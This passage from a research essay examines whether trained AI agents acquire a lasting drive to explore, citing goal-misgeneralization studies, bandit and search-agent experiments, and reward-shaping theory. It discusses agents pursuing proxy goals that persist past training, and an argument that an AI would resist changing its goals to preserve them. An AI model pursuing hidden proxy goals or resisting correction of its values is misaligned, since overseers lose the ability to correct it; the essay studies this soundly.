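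A taste for exploration is more likely to show up during training. Suppose an agent trains in mazes whose exits are out of sight at the start. An agent that cared only about new places would have no reason to leave, and training would soon correct it. An agent that wants the exit but also likes new places is harder to correct, because until it sees the exit, it can make the same moves as an agent that wants only to leave. Once the exit comes into view, it may still explore any remaining corridors before leaving. If each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by 0.1 per cent, a 20-step detour reduces it by about 2 per cent, so training discourages the detour only weakly.

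A taste for new places may also be easier to learn than a calculation of when to explore. Hubinger and colleagues describe a proxy goal, which stands in for the intended goal, as work that training has done in advance. A network that already treats new places as good doesn't have to work out at every fork how a discovery might lead to reward, so it can use its limited computation for planning. Samuelson and Swinkels gave a similar reason why evolution would make people want things besides descendants. Relying on a proxy works only while it remains reliably connected to the reward.

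Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason why the proxy goal might be only a stage in training. To explore only as a means, a network must predict both what its actions will reveal and how those discoveries lead to reward. The second ability is of little use without the first. Training that improves a network in small steps may therefore produce the proxy goal first and the intended goal later, if at all. The argument so far is compatible with the view that exploration drives fade.

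Whether training replaces the proxy depends partly on how often pursuing it leads to bad results. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call an environment "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly in it and still do badly by the designer's measure. They prove that if such environments are rare enough in training, an agent that always pursues the proxy can still pass training.

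For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one training maze in 1,000 penalises needless exploration. An agent that explores everywhere loses at most 0.001 on average, and training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score will not correct this. If 90 per cent of later mazes penalise needless exploration by more than 0.5, the agent will lose more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows that such an agent could pass training, but it does not show that training is likely to produce one.

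More varied training usually breaks accidental links between a proxy and the reward, but Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that some links may survive. They expect networks to learn the goals most consistently correlated with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training on many tasks could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. They do not apply this argument to exploration, but information is also useful in many tasks. If a means helps with nearly every goal, as in instrumental convergence, nearly every training task will reinforce it.

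But varied training also includes more cases where extra information is useless. If those cases are common and looking for information uses up limited resources, training will favour agents that can tell when to stop.

### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic demonstration of an agent pursuing a means after it stops being useful. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests, and picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes reversed that ratio, which made half the keys useless.

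The standard training run in these experiments lasted 200 million steps and covered 100,000 automatically generated levels. In the test mazes, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because keys provided more frequent feedback than chests and were still correlated with reward. The agent received no reward for the keys themselves, so the preference for them arose in the network.

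The experiment shows that training can produce an agent that keeps pursuing a means that is no longer useful. It does not show a drive to explore, because picking up a key teaches the agent nothing. The network also had no memory and received only one frame at a time, so it could not favor unvisited places unless the screen showed where it had been.

It is also unclear whether the agent had a goal or only a strong habit. In a related experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They then made the wall passable. One output of the network chose actions, and another predicted future reward. The predicted reward was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two parts of the network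 had learned different proxies, so no single objective explains both.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and saw the same failure. But when they trained an agent with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, it learned to fetch coins from anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

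Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find such corrective levels automatically, using methods that keep selecting levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. One of their test games is a new version of keys and chests, in which ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Across their experiments, standard training produced agents that pursued the proxy. The new methods produced such agents less often, but still did so sometimes.

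If an agent had learned to explore for its own sake, such a method would keep selecting mazes with the exit in plain view as long as the agent wasted time in side corridors. The designer would need to be able to generate those mazes and score them correctly.

### Language models that explore too little

If training readily turned exploration into a drive, language-model agents should explore too much. In simple tests, they often explore too little.

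Many of these tests are bandit problems, gambling games like the one the small recurrent network played, but often with more than two arms. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often settle on a worse arm early unless the instructions tell them to explore. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), models that reason before answering explored in a fairly human way, but did not explore effectively with four arms. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes agents that had 50 chances to delegate work to one of two partners. They typically chose one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was worse.

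Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, studied how training changes this. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on five-armed bandit games of 50 pulls, then tested it on 64 games of 300 pulls. One version learned from the payouts. Another earned reward for making the same choice as UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the arm with the highest value of

$$Q_t(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}},$$

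where $Q_t(a)$ is the average payout of arm $a$ so far, $N_t(a)$ is how often the algorithm has tried it, $t$ is the number of pulls so far and $C$ sets the size of the bonus.

| Agent | Chose the best arm | Chose the arm with the best average so far | Games with no pull of the best arm after the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Trained on payouts | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
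| Trained to copy UCB | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |

Training improved the model's average performance but made it stop exploring sooner. The percentages in the last column represent very few games, since 9.4 per cent is six out of 64 and 4.7 per cent is three.

The model's written reasoning gives clearer evidence. In 98 per cent of cases, the version trained to copy UCB used a bonus of $C\sqrt{\log(N_t(a)+1)/N_t(a)}$, which depends only on how often it has tried that arm. With $C=0.5$, UCB's bonus for an arm it has tried twice rises from 0.61 at the 20th pull to 0.84 at the 300th, so UCB eventually returns to neglected arms and never permanently stops exploring. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the model tries the arm again, so training removed this feature even though the model was copying UCB. Chen and colleagues explain that UCB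 itself mostly picks the best-looking arm late in a game, so the model could earn nearly all of the reward by doing the same.

Ye and colleagues found a similar effect in their text games. They gave models up to 100 steps to explore without a task. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent of the items on the checklist before it was trained on tasks, and 18.8 per cent afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, found 89.5 per cent. This result and GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in unfamiliar games suggest that not all language models explore poorly. But these agents were exploring either on instruction or to win, so their success is not evidence of a drive.

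### Learning to explore from task reward

Language models can also learn to explore from task reward alone, as the small gambling network did. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at each task and let it write notes after a failure. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by the reward that follows within the same attempt. Jiang and colleagues also gave it credit for later attempts:

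$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,m-n}g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward still to come in attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward from a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts. With $\gamma$ at 0.6, an action in a failed first attempt gets 60 per cent of the credit for a success in the second attempt, or 36 per cent for one in the third. Training can therefore reward a useful discovery even in an attempt that fails.

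In the puzzle game Minesweeper, this agent succeeded on its first attempt 44.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.0 per cent for the best agent from ordinary training. By the third attempt, its success rate was 74.4 per cent and the other agent's was 55.1 per cent. The first agent also did better on kinds of household task that were not in its training. These agents improved while their weights were fixed, so the exploration strategy was in the network.

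The title's word "induces" is a little strong. Jiang and colleagues found that the untrained model's action sequences were the most varied. Ordinary training greatly reduced this variety, and training across attempts preserved more of it. Each trial also ended as soon as the agent succeeded, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the agent would have kept exploring a task it had already solved.

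### Agents that keep searching

Agents that answer questions with a search tool come closer to seeking information after it stops being useful. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained such an agent with a reward that depended only on its final answer. By step 50 of training, it was searching on nearly every question. The share of its searches made after it had found enough evidence kept rising, to about half. Yet the agent needed the tool less as training went on, since the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7 per cent at step 100 to 24.3 per cent at step 300.

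This could be a means that has outlived its use, but an agent whose only goal was correct answers would behave the same way. Searching carried no penalty during training, so even a tiny chance of finding a mistake would justify another search.

Tang and colleagues then tried penalizing searches. A fixed penalty made the agent skip searches it needed, and accuracy fell. They got better results by penalizing only correct answers that had used more searches than necessary. Trained this way, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.97 searches per question and answered 48.7 per cent correctly across seven tests. Search-R1, an earlier agent of the same size, averaged 1.25 searches and 42.9 per cent. Another earlier agent was slightly more accurate, at 49.8 per cent, but used more than twice as many searches as the new one. If the new agent had a drive to search, penalizing unnecessary searches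 was enough to overcome it.

Rewarding only the answer can lead agents to search too little as well as too much. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes agents that made redundant searches but also sometimes failed to search when they needed to.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found wasted searches in larger models too. When they gradually raised the number of searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make per question to 19, its accuracy stopped improving at about seven, but its costs kept rising. Models also searched when given unanswerable questions, such as who will be president of the United States in 2075. Across nine models, adding search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined to answer from 54.7 to 47.7 per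 cent.

Agents can keep searching even when they judge the results useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that could stop working and return irrelevant text. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the question could not affect what the agent did next. The agents whose judgments they recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped on one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of them right when the researchers made it answer at that point.

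Zhang and colleagues also checked what made agents stop. They compared agents at the same step whose latest result was useless, where one had seen something useful earlier and the other had not. If agents stopped because useless results were piling up, the one that had seen nothing useful should stop more often. None of the four open models showed this pattern without help. The three smaller ones tended to answer on the eighth action when told they had eight, and on the sixteenth when told they had sixteen. Only Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without being prompted.

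This is poor evidence of curiosity, because an agent that wanted information for its own sake would also have a reason to stop using a tool that provided none. The agents seem to have used the tool out of habit until something stopped them.

Task training thus reduced exploration in bandit problems and increased it in question answering. Much of the difference is probably due to what the agent gives up by exploring. In a bandit problem, trying an uncertain arm means forgoing the expected reward from a better one. In Tang and colleagues' first experiment, searching carried no penalty and often helped. The theory of internalisation predicts that training will preserve a means under those conditions, though perhaps only as a habit.

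### Curiosity copied from people

A language model that appears curious may have learned this from human writing, as the agent on the virtual island might have. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate and describe cases where models took on personas with goals. Developers may also train an assistant to be curious as part of its character.

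Curiosity from these sources could still be a lasting drive, but it would not support the counter-reply that agents become curious because limited learners need to explore. A model could copy curiosity from people even if it had never needed to explore.

The experiments with small models suggest that some of their exploration comes from this earlier stage. Jiang and colleagues' model's behavior was most varied before reinforcement learning, and Ye and colleagues' models explored more widely before they trained on tasks. But the excess searching grew during reinforcement learning. Researchers could separate the two sources by giving the same training to networks that, like Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent, have never seen human text.

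### Telling a drive from a strategy

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a trained network will give up task reward to get information it has learned is useless. The agents that kept searching after they had enough evidence lost no reward by doing so, and the agents with the broken tool had not finished their task. The key-collecting agent gave up reward, but not to gain information.

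Such a test would have to separate a drive from a habit as well as from a strategy. An agent with a conditional strategy explores when it expects the information to help. An agent with a habit explores whenever its situation resembles one where exploring used to help. An agent with a drive explores in order to find something out. Suppose that an agent can see the exit of a maze and also a door to a side room:

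| What opening the door offers | Strategy | Habit | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information that could improve a later choice | Opens it | Opens it | Opens it |
| New but useless information, at no cost | Could do either | Opens it | Opens it |
| New but useless information, at a small cost in task reward | Leaves it shut | Opens it | Opens it |
| Nothing new, at the same cost | Leaves it shut | Opens it | Leaves it shut |

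Researchers could test whether the need to explore produces the drive by training two groups of identical networks with the same task reward and no bonus. One group would have to search for the exits of its mazes, and the other would always get a map. The researchers would then fix the weights, let both groups enter the side rooms, and vary how much task reward they must give up to do so. If the counter-reply is right, the networks that had to search should give up more reward to see something new.

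It is hard to make sure the agent knows the information is useless. If side rooms appear in training and never contain anything helpful, the task reward will teach the agent to ignore them. If they first appear in the test, the agent has good reason to check whether they matter. One solution is to use agents that can learn with their weights fixed, as Jiang and colleagues' could, and let them open a few dozen rooms during the test itself. By then, an agent with a good strategy should have learned that the rooms' contents never affect its reward. With a language model, the researchers could also ask a copy whether it expects the next room to help, as Zhang and colleagues did with search results. It would be good evidence of a drive if the agent predicted no benefit but still gave up reward to open rooms with new contents, and did not do so for rooms it had already seen.

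## Do exploration heuristics fade once an agent is competent?

Exploration heuristics can fade in four ways as an agent becomes competent. An exploration bonus can shrink as the agent gains experience, or the designer can construct it so that it never changes which behaviour is best, or switch it off. A capable agent might also replace the bonus with a calculation of what information is worth. All four work under some conditions, but an agent in a changing or very large world has good reason to keep exploring, and some bonuses keep rewarding exploration even when there is no reason left to explore. A network may also keep what it learned from a bonus after the bonus is gone.

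### Bonuses that run out

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between the same two options. It knows from long experience that one is worth 0.60, and it correctly estimates that the other is worth 0.50. At each step, the agent adds any exploration bonus to each option's value and picks the option with the higher total.

With no bonus, it always picks the known option. Now give the alternative a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried it. The known option's bonus is negligible, because the agent has taken it so often. The agent keeps picking the alternative as long as

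$$0.50+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}>0.60,$$

which stops being true at $n=100$. It therefore explores for about 100 tries, gives up about 10 units of reward in total, and then stays with the known option for good. A bonus of $1/(1+n)$ shrinks much faster. It ends exploration after nine tries, at a cost of 0.9.

Kolter and Ng (2009) compare these two formulas in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*. The one that shrinks faster suits a learner that starts with beliefs about its world and updates them. After $n$ observations of an action, counting the learner's initial beliefs as observations, one more can shift the probabilities it predicts by at most $2/(1+n)$ in total, so the learner can gain less and less from another try. Kolter and Ng prove that an agent with this bonus, given a large enough multiplier, does nearly as well as a Bayes-optimal learner on all but a limited number of steps.

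The disadvantage is that the agent may settle on the worse option forever. Suppose the known option always gives a reward of 0.60, while the alternative gives 1 with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.70. The agent values the alternative at the average reward from its own tries plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of tries, $n$. If the bonus is $1/(1+n)$ and the first try gives nothing, the alternative's value falls to 0.50 and the agent never tries it again. This happens 30 per cent of the time. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the agent can give up no earlier than after three failures in a row, which have a probability of 2.7 per cent.

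A larger multiplier helps in this example but is not a general solution. Kolter and Ng prove that for any bonus that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, whatever its multiplier, there is an environment in which the agent has more than a 15 per cent chance of underperforming for an unlimited number of steps. They add that Bayes-optimal learners can have the same fault. The caterpillar with five days to live is an example. So an agent that has stopped exploring may not have learned its task.

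Other bonuses never run out. One example is the recency bonus, which Sorg and colleagues used to reward their forgetful bird for neglected actions. A version for the two options would be

$$0.11\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right),$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the option. While the agent keeps taking the known option, $c$ is 1 for that option and its bonus is zero. Meanwhile the alternative's bonus grows. After 11 steps it is exactly 0.10, which makes the totals equal, and after 12 it is slightly more, so the agent tries the alternative again and $c$ goes back to 1. The agent returns every 12 steps forever, however well it knows that the alternative is worse. This costs it about 1.4 per cent of its reward.

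How often the agent goes back depends heavily on the size of the bonus. With a multiplier of 0.10 instead of 0.11, the bonus would never quite make up the difference, so the agent would never go back. With 0.20, it would go back every third step.

### Bonuses that cancel out

A designer can also leave a bonus on but make sure that it can't change what the best behaviour is. The basic method, potential-based shaping, dates from a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and two colleagues. As Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, explain, the designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in the score:

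$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards as before.

For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, a side room in a maze has a potential of 10, and everywhere else has a potential of zero. The agent earns 9.9 for entering the room and loses 10 for leaving it. If it leaves on the next step, that loss is discounted to 9.9 at the moment of entry, so the visit earns nothing overall. If it stays, it loses 0.1 at every step, and over an unlimited stay these discounted losses also add up to 9.9. An agent early in training that has not yet learned about the later losses may still enter for the immediate reward, which is how the bonus helps it explore.

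In general, the long-run value of each action $a$ under the new reward is

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. Lidayan and colleagues use history-based scores to extend this idea from the agent's current state to what it has learned.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues also describe Eric Wiewiora's 2003 result that this kind of bonus is equivalent to starting the learner with well-chosen initial values. The bonus would then be no more permanent than a first guess, which experience can correct. But the result does not cover potentials that change over time, and most curiosity rewards change because they depend on what the agent has already seen.

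The added rewards also cancel out only if they have all been subtracted by the end of an episode, meaning one attempt at the task. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues did this for curiosity rewards by subtracting the whole accumulated bonus at the last step. This worked in small grid worlds, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained this way never scored in Montezuma's Revenge.

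A late penalty must be very large to cancel an early bonus. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the penalty at the end would have to be about 23,000 units for each unit of bonus received at the start. Penalties of this size prevented any further learning.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues propose a replacement that corrects the bonus at each step. The system estimates future task reward and future bonus separately. If an action's estimated task reward is lower than that of the agent's current policy, the system reduces the action's bonus until its total is lower too. If the estimated task reward is at least as high, the system raises the bonus where necessary so that the agent does not reject the action for lack of novelty.

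Suppose that, in the choice between 0.60 and 0.50, the 0.50 option has a permanent bonus of 0.15. An agent that simply added the bonus would value that option at 0.65 and prefer it forever. The correction cuts the bonus to just under 0.10, so the known option stays ahead. Where no action has yet led to any task reward, all actions are tied on that measure, and the bonus can still steer the agent towards unfamiliar rooms.

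Forbes, Wang and colleagues prove that the correction preserves the best policies if the estimates are accurate and the learning algorithm does not settle on a policy that a small change would improve. The proof covers only the training environment, so a network that has learned to explore there might still explore in another environment where exploring is a mistake.

### Switching curiosity off

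Byrnes thinks designers will probably be able to turn curiosity off. In an account last revised in January 2026, he argues that a general AI that learns from scratch will need a curiosity reward early in training because it starts out knowing nothing about the world or itself, which he calls a bootstrapping issue. Later, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, will have learned that seeking new information and surprises tends to help with inventions. It will then seek both as if it were innately curious, and will no longer need the reward.

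This answers the commenter on Soares's post who asked how a mind could get as far as planning its own investigations without a curiosity drive. Byrnes agrees that it probably couldn't, but he does not conclude that the drive must last. He also doubts that curiosity alone would be enough to get such an AI started. Without direction, the AI might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, so it may also need an early interest in things such as human language. An agent built on a trained language model might skip much of this stage, since it starts with a lot of knowledge.

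Byrnes's prediction is about AI that does not exist yet, but Forbes and colleagues tested the switch on much simpler agents. They trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with random network distillation (RND), a popular bonus that rewards observations a second network has not yet learned to predict. Using a method called policy-invariant explicit shaping, they multiplied the bonus by a weight that started at one and fell steadily to zero by the halfway point of training, after which only the task reward counted.

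The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered in the second half of training. Agents that kept a corrected bonus maintained their scores. The best version left the bonus uncorrected at the start and phased in the correction as the estimates improved. Over 20 runs, it also did better than agents whose bonus was never corrected.

This seems to be evidence against the idea that a designer can simply remove the bonus, but the agents differed from Byrnes's inventor, an AI that has learned that information helps with its task. Task reward is so rare in Montezuma's Revenge that an agent has little chance to learn this. The bonus had rewarded the agents directly for novelty, and they may have had no other reason to go to new rooms. An agent that has learned to explore because it helps with its task should do better when the bonus is removed.

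The timing could also have been wrong. Forbes and colleagues chose the halfway point to leave time to explore with the bonus and then settle down without it. They tested only that schedule. A designer who could tell when the agent was competent might wait until then to reduce the bonus.

### Replacing curiosity with a calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do without curiosity even if nobody removes it. Their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* answers the objection that calculation could never replace instinct because nobody can foresee what most discoveries will be good for. In their example, someone notices an odd patch of soil, digs for no particular reason and finds treasure. They argue that a mind with no taste for discovery could study such cases and form a general concept of information that proves valuable for non-obvious reasons. It could then adopt a policy,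 such as always investigating a strange squawk from the bathroom but investigating discoloured soil only when that takes little effort, and improve the policy based on the results.

Such a policy would in time outperform human curiosity, which evolved long before science existed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the mathematics of lightning often bores students, although it is much more useful than stories about Thor. They write that even an AI that began with a basic curiosity drive might choose to replace it with something more efficient.

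They also describe what fading would look like in an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and one of those galaxies trying every plausible recipe, never repeating one. Once it no longer expected any real improvement, it would switch all at once to making the best recipe it had found, and never try another.

However, an agent that can replace its curiosity may have no reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because it can foresee that there would be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that already valued finding things out for its own sake would keep its curiosity, because it can foresee that it would find out less without it. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept this, since they say that the pressure towards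 efficiency applies to AIs that don't already prefer to explore in an emotional way. Their argument is a strong reason to doubt that a capable mind would acquire curiosity, but a weaker reason to expect a mind that already has it to give it up.

An AI could also do both, calculating which information would help with its other goals and separately using some resources to explore things it was merely curious about.

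Whether curiosity fades by this route therefore depends on whether training made it a goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave that open. In a footnote, they allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though they think these would be very unlikely to resemble human curiosity. Another of their imaginary AIs likes code that uses memory elegantly. This preference was useful long ago for a different goal, which the AI has since outgrown, but gradient descent had already made it part of the AI's mind. According to the counter-reply, the same thing could happen to exploration.

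### Learning when to stop

Unlike a bonus with a fixed formula, a more flexible reward can take account of whether the agent has found what it was looking for. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) returned to the optimal reward problem, which Singh and colleagues had tackled by testing thousands of simple reward functions. They used a neural network as the reward function, which calculated each reward from everything the agent had seen and done in its life so far and the rewards it had received. They trained this network by gradient methods so that agents who learned from it collected more task reward over their lives. Every agent began with a random policy, so only the reward function carried anything over from one life to the next.

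In a world called Empty Rooms, each life lasted 200 episodes. An invisible goal stayed in one place throughout a life but moved between lives. The agent received learned reward for going to unvisited places until it found the goal. After that, it received reward for going straight back to the goal, and it stopped exploring. Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward function had captured the fact that these worlds contain exactly one goal.

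For comparison, other agents received a count-based bonus or a prediction-error bonus on top of the task reward. Both bonuses kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal, which interfered with returning to it.

Another world contained three objects whose values changed from life to life. Object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. C is the best choice on average, at 0.25 per episode, but an agent that tries both A and C and then sticks with the better one can expect about 0.40 per episode from then on. The learned reward led agents to try A and C in the first few episodes and then return to whichever was worth more. It punished them for going to B throughout, so it encouraged them to explore only the objects that might turn out to be the best.

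These results favour the view that heuristics fade. When a search for the best reward can choose one that depends on the agent's history, it finds one that stops encouraging exploration once exploration is no longer useful. But agents did much worse when Zheng and colleagues limited the reward network's input to the current step, because the network could no longer distinguish new places from old ones or determine whether the agent had already found the goal.

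Agents can also learn when to stop exploring without any intrinsic reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model with three billion parameters to estimate the value of each action from its recent history and always take the one with the highest estimate. This objective doesn't reward exploration, but each problem appeared an average of 30 times in a row before a new one replaced it, so what the model learned early could help it later.

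On gambling problems with three arms, this agent scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is always choosing the best arm. Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by sampling from its beliefs, scored 0.61. The agent's choices varied at first and became more predictable with experience. In a small maze with holes in the floor, it covered a wide area in early attempts and later kept mostly to the routes that led to the goal. In one maze that Rentschler and Roberts examined closely, it spent about 9 per cent of its time in the holes during the first three attempts and 0.2 per cent after the seventh.

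In the gambling problems, agents explored even when training gave them no credit for later attempts. Rentschler and Roberts think that the network's estimates vary almost randomly when it has little experience, which makes it behave like a learner that samples from its beliefs. If so, its exploration comes from noise that shrinks as evidence accumulates, and it would fade on its own. In the maze, where a discovery takes several moves to lead to a reward, removing the credit for later attempts lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

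The title's claim needs some qualification. The model learned from records of agents that acted completely at random, so its training data already contained plenty of exploration. Rentschler and Roberts also say that exploration vanished when the problem changed after every attempt. Their evidence is that the agent's score fell almost to zero. But if each problem appears only once, nothing the agent learns about it can help, so even a very curious agent would score about zero.

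The agent also sometimes stopped too soon. In some trials it found a goal early by luck and explored no further, and in others it never found the goal.

### Changing worlds and very large ones

Stopping exploration makes sense only if what the agent has learned stays true. Suppose the option worth 0.50 suddenly becomes worth 0.80. An agent whose bonus ran out after 100 tries will never find out. The agent with the recency bonus will try the option again within 12 steps and, provided it corrects its estimate at once, gain 0.20 at every step from then on. Its checks lose about 8.3 units of reward per thousand steps, which it makes up in 42 steps at the new value.

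Zheng and colleagues built a world in which objects A and C were worth 1 and −1 and swapped values every 250 episodes. Each agent's life lasted 1,000 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the agent for going to the object that was still the best. This made the agent's behaviour less predictable just before each swap, and it adapted to the new values faster than agents with other rewards.

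An agent that seeks information may behave much like one that seeks reward when the environment keeps changing. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) compared ideal versions of both strategies in a search for food under such conditions, and found that they shifted between exploring and exploiting in similar ways as uncertainty rose and fell. The reward-seeking strategy earned slightly more on average, while the information-seeking one had steadier results.

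Fading is hard to observe because an agent that wants information for its own sake will also stop exploring when it has nothing left to learn about its environment. It would still have the drive, and would explore again in the next unfamiliar place. A designer who watched it stop exploring in one environment could easily conclude that its curiosity had gone.

A large world can keep an exploration bonus from fading, just as a changing one can. A count-based bonus shrinks only for what the agent has already tried, and in a large world there is always something it hasn't. Another of Zheng and colleagues' worlds, with a key and three boxes in random positions, has more than three billion possible states. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ falls to 0.10 after 100 visits, and at 1,000 steps per second an agent would take about nine and a half years to visit every state that many times. Kolter and Ng's limit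 on how long their agent can keep making mistakes also grows in proportion to the number of states and actions.

In practice, an agent in a large world has to treat similar states as the same, so how quickly its exploration bonus fades depends on which states it counts as similar. The bonus for a room shrinks quickly if the agent treats the room as the same wherever the key is, but hardly at all if every arrangement counts as new. The learned reward avoided this problem because it captured the one relevant fact, that an agent needs the key before it can open any box. Agents trained only on the task reward never learned to open a box.

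The real world is large and keeps changing, so some exploration will probably always be worthwhile for an agent working in it. Continued exploration would then be weak evidence that the agent has a drive to explore, since an agent that calculated the value of information would keep exploring too.

### The noisy television

Exploration can also persist where there is nothing to learn. The standard example is an agent with a curiosity reward that keeps watching a television showing random images. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* traces the problem to Schmidhuber's work in 1991 and describes it as still open.

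Suppose the television shows one of 1,024 images at random each time the agent presses a button. Even an agent with a perfect model of the television can assign the next image a probability of only 1/1,024. A reward for surprise therefore gives the agent 10 bits for each press, however long it has been pressing. A corridor it has learned to predict gives it no reward. As the agent becomes more competent, it gets less reward from the rest of the world, so the television becomes relatively more attractive.

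A count-based bonus would eventually fade in this case, after the agent had seen each image many times. But if the screen showed static, with 100 dots that were each black or white at random, there would be about $10^{30}$ possible images. Practically every image the agent saw would be new, so the bonus would stay at its maximum.

A reward for information gain fades once the agent has learned that the images are random. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a similar reward for learning progress, which the agent receives only when its predictions improve. Noise produces no lasting improvement, so the agent moves on. The proposal draws on evidence that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore, although the adults who kept returning to Modirshanechi and colleagues' random pictures seem to have followed novelty instead. One weakness is that the agent cannot tell noise from a subject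 it is not yet able to learn.

Lidayan and colleagues split a standard prediction-error reward into two parts. The first draws the agent to places that a fixed model predicts badly. It is a potential, so the agent loses the reward when it leaves and gains nothing more by staying. The second rewards the agent each time its own model predicts a fixed set of past experiences more accurately than ever before. The agent can't keep earning this second reward by watching television.

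Similar things happen in ordinary games, not just with artificial inputs like random images. Agents that play Montezuma's Revenge with the RND bonus tend to take up a risky behaviour that researchers named "dancing with skulls". Forbes and colleagues (2024) report that these agents become noticeably risk-seeking once they have used up the easily obtained intrinsic reward. The safe parts of the game have become familiar, and danger is one of the few remaining sources of that reward. In this case, competence shifted exploration toward danger more than it reduced it.

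### Off-switches in new conditions

A learned off-switch for exploration depends on the conditions in which it was learned. The reward function from Empty Rooms stops rewarding exploration once the agent finds the goal, because there was always exactly one. It would presumably end the search after the first goal in a world with two, even if the second were better, and keep the agent searching for its whole life in a world with none. The reward function learned with a swap every 250 episodes might likewise disrupt the agent's behavior at the wrong time if swaps came every 400.

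Zheng and colleagues tested other changes, but not these. They reversed the agent's controls, so left became right and up became down. New agents could still learn from the reward function, because it rewarded what happened in the world rather than particular movements. The reward function also worked for agents with extra moves and for agents that used a different learning algorithm. By contrast, trained policies transferred to agents with reversed controls did badly.

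Curiosity that takes the form of a goal may thus survive changes that would break a habit. This makes it more useful, but the goal could also persist after conditions change and its off-switch stops working. Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent failed in much the same way.

Exploration can also persist because of the learner's own limits, as it did in the forgetful bird.

### What stays in the network after the bonus has gone

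Deleting a bonus immediately changes the training signal but not the network's weights. The network may keep or lose what it learned from the bonus, depending on later training.

In a variant of the earlier choice between 0.60 and 0.50, the agent has learned a single value for each option from rewards that included a constant bonus of 0.15 for the alternative, instead of adding a bonus when it chooses. It therefore values the alternative at 0.65 and always picks it. The designer then removes the bonus.

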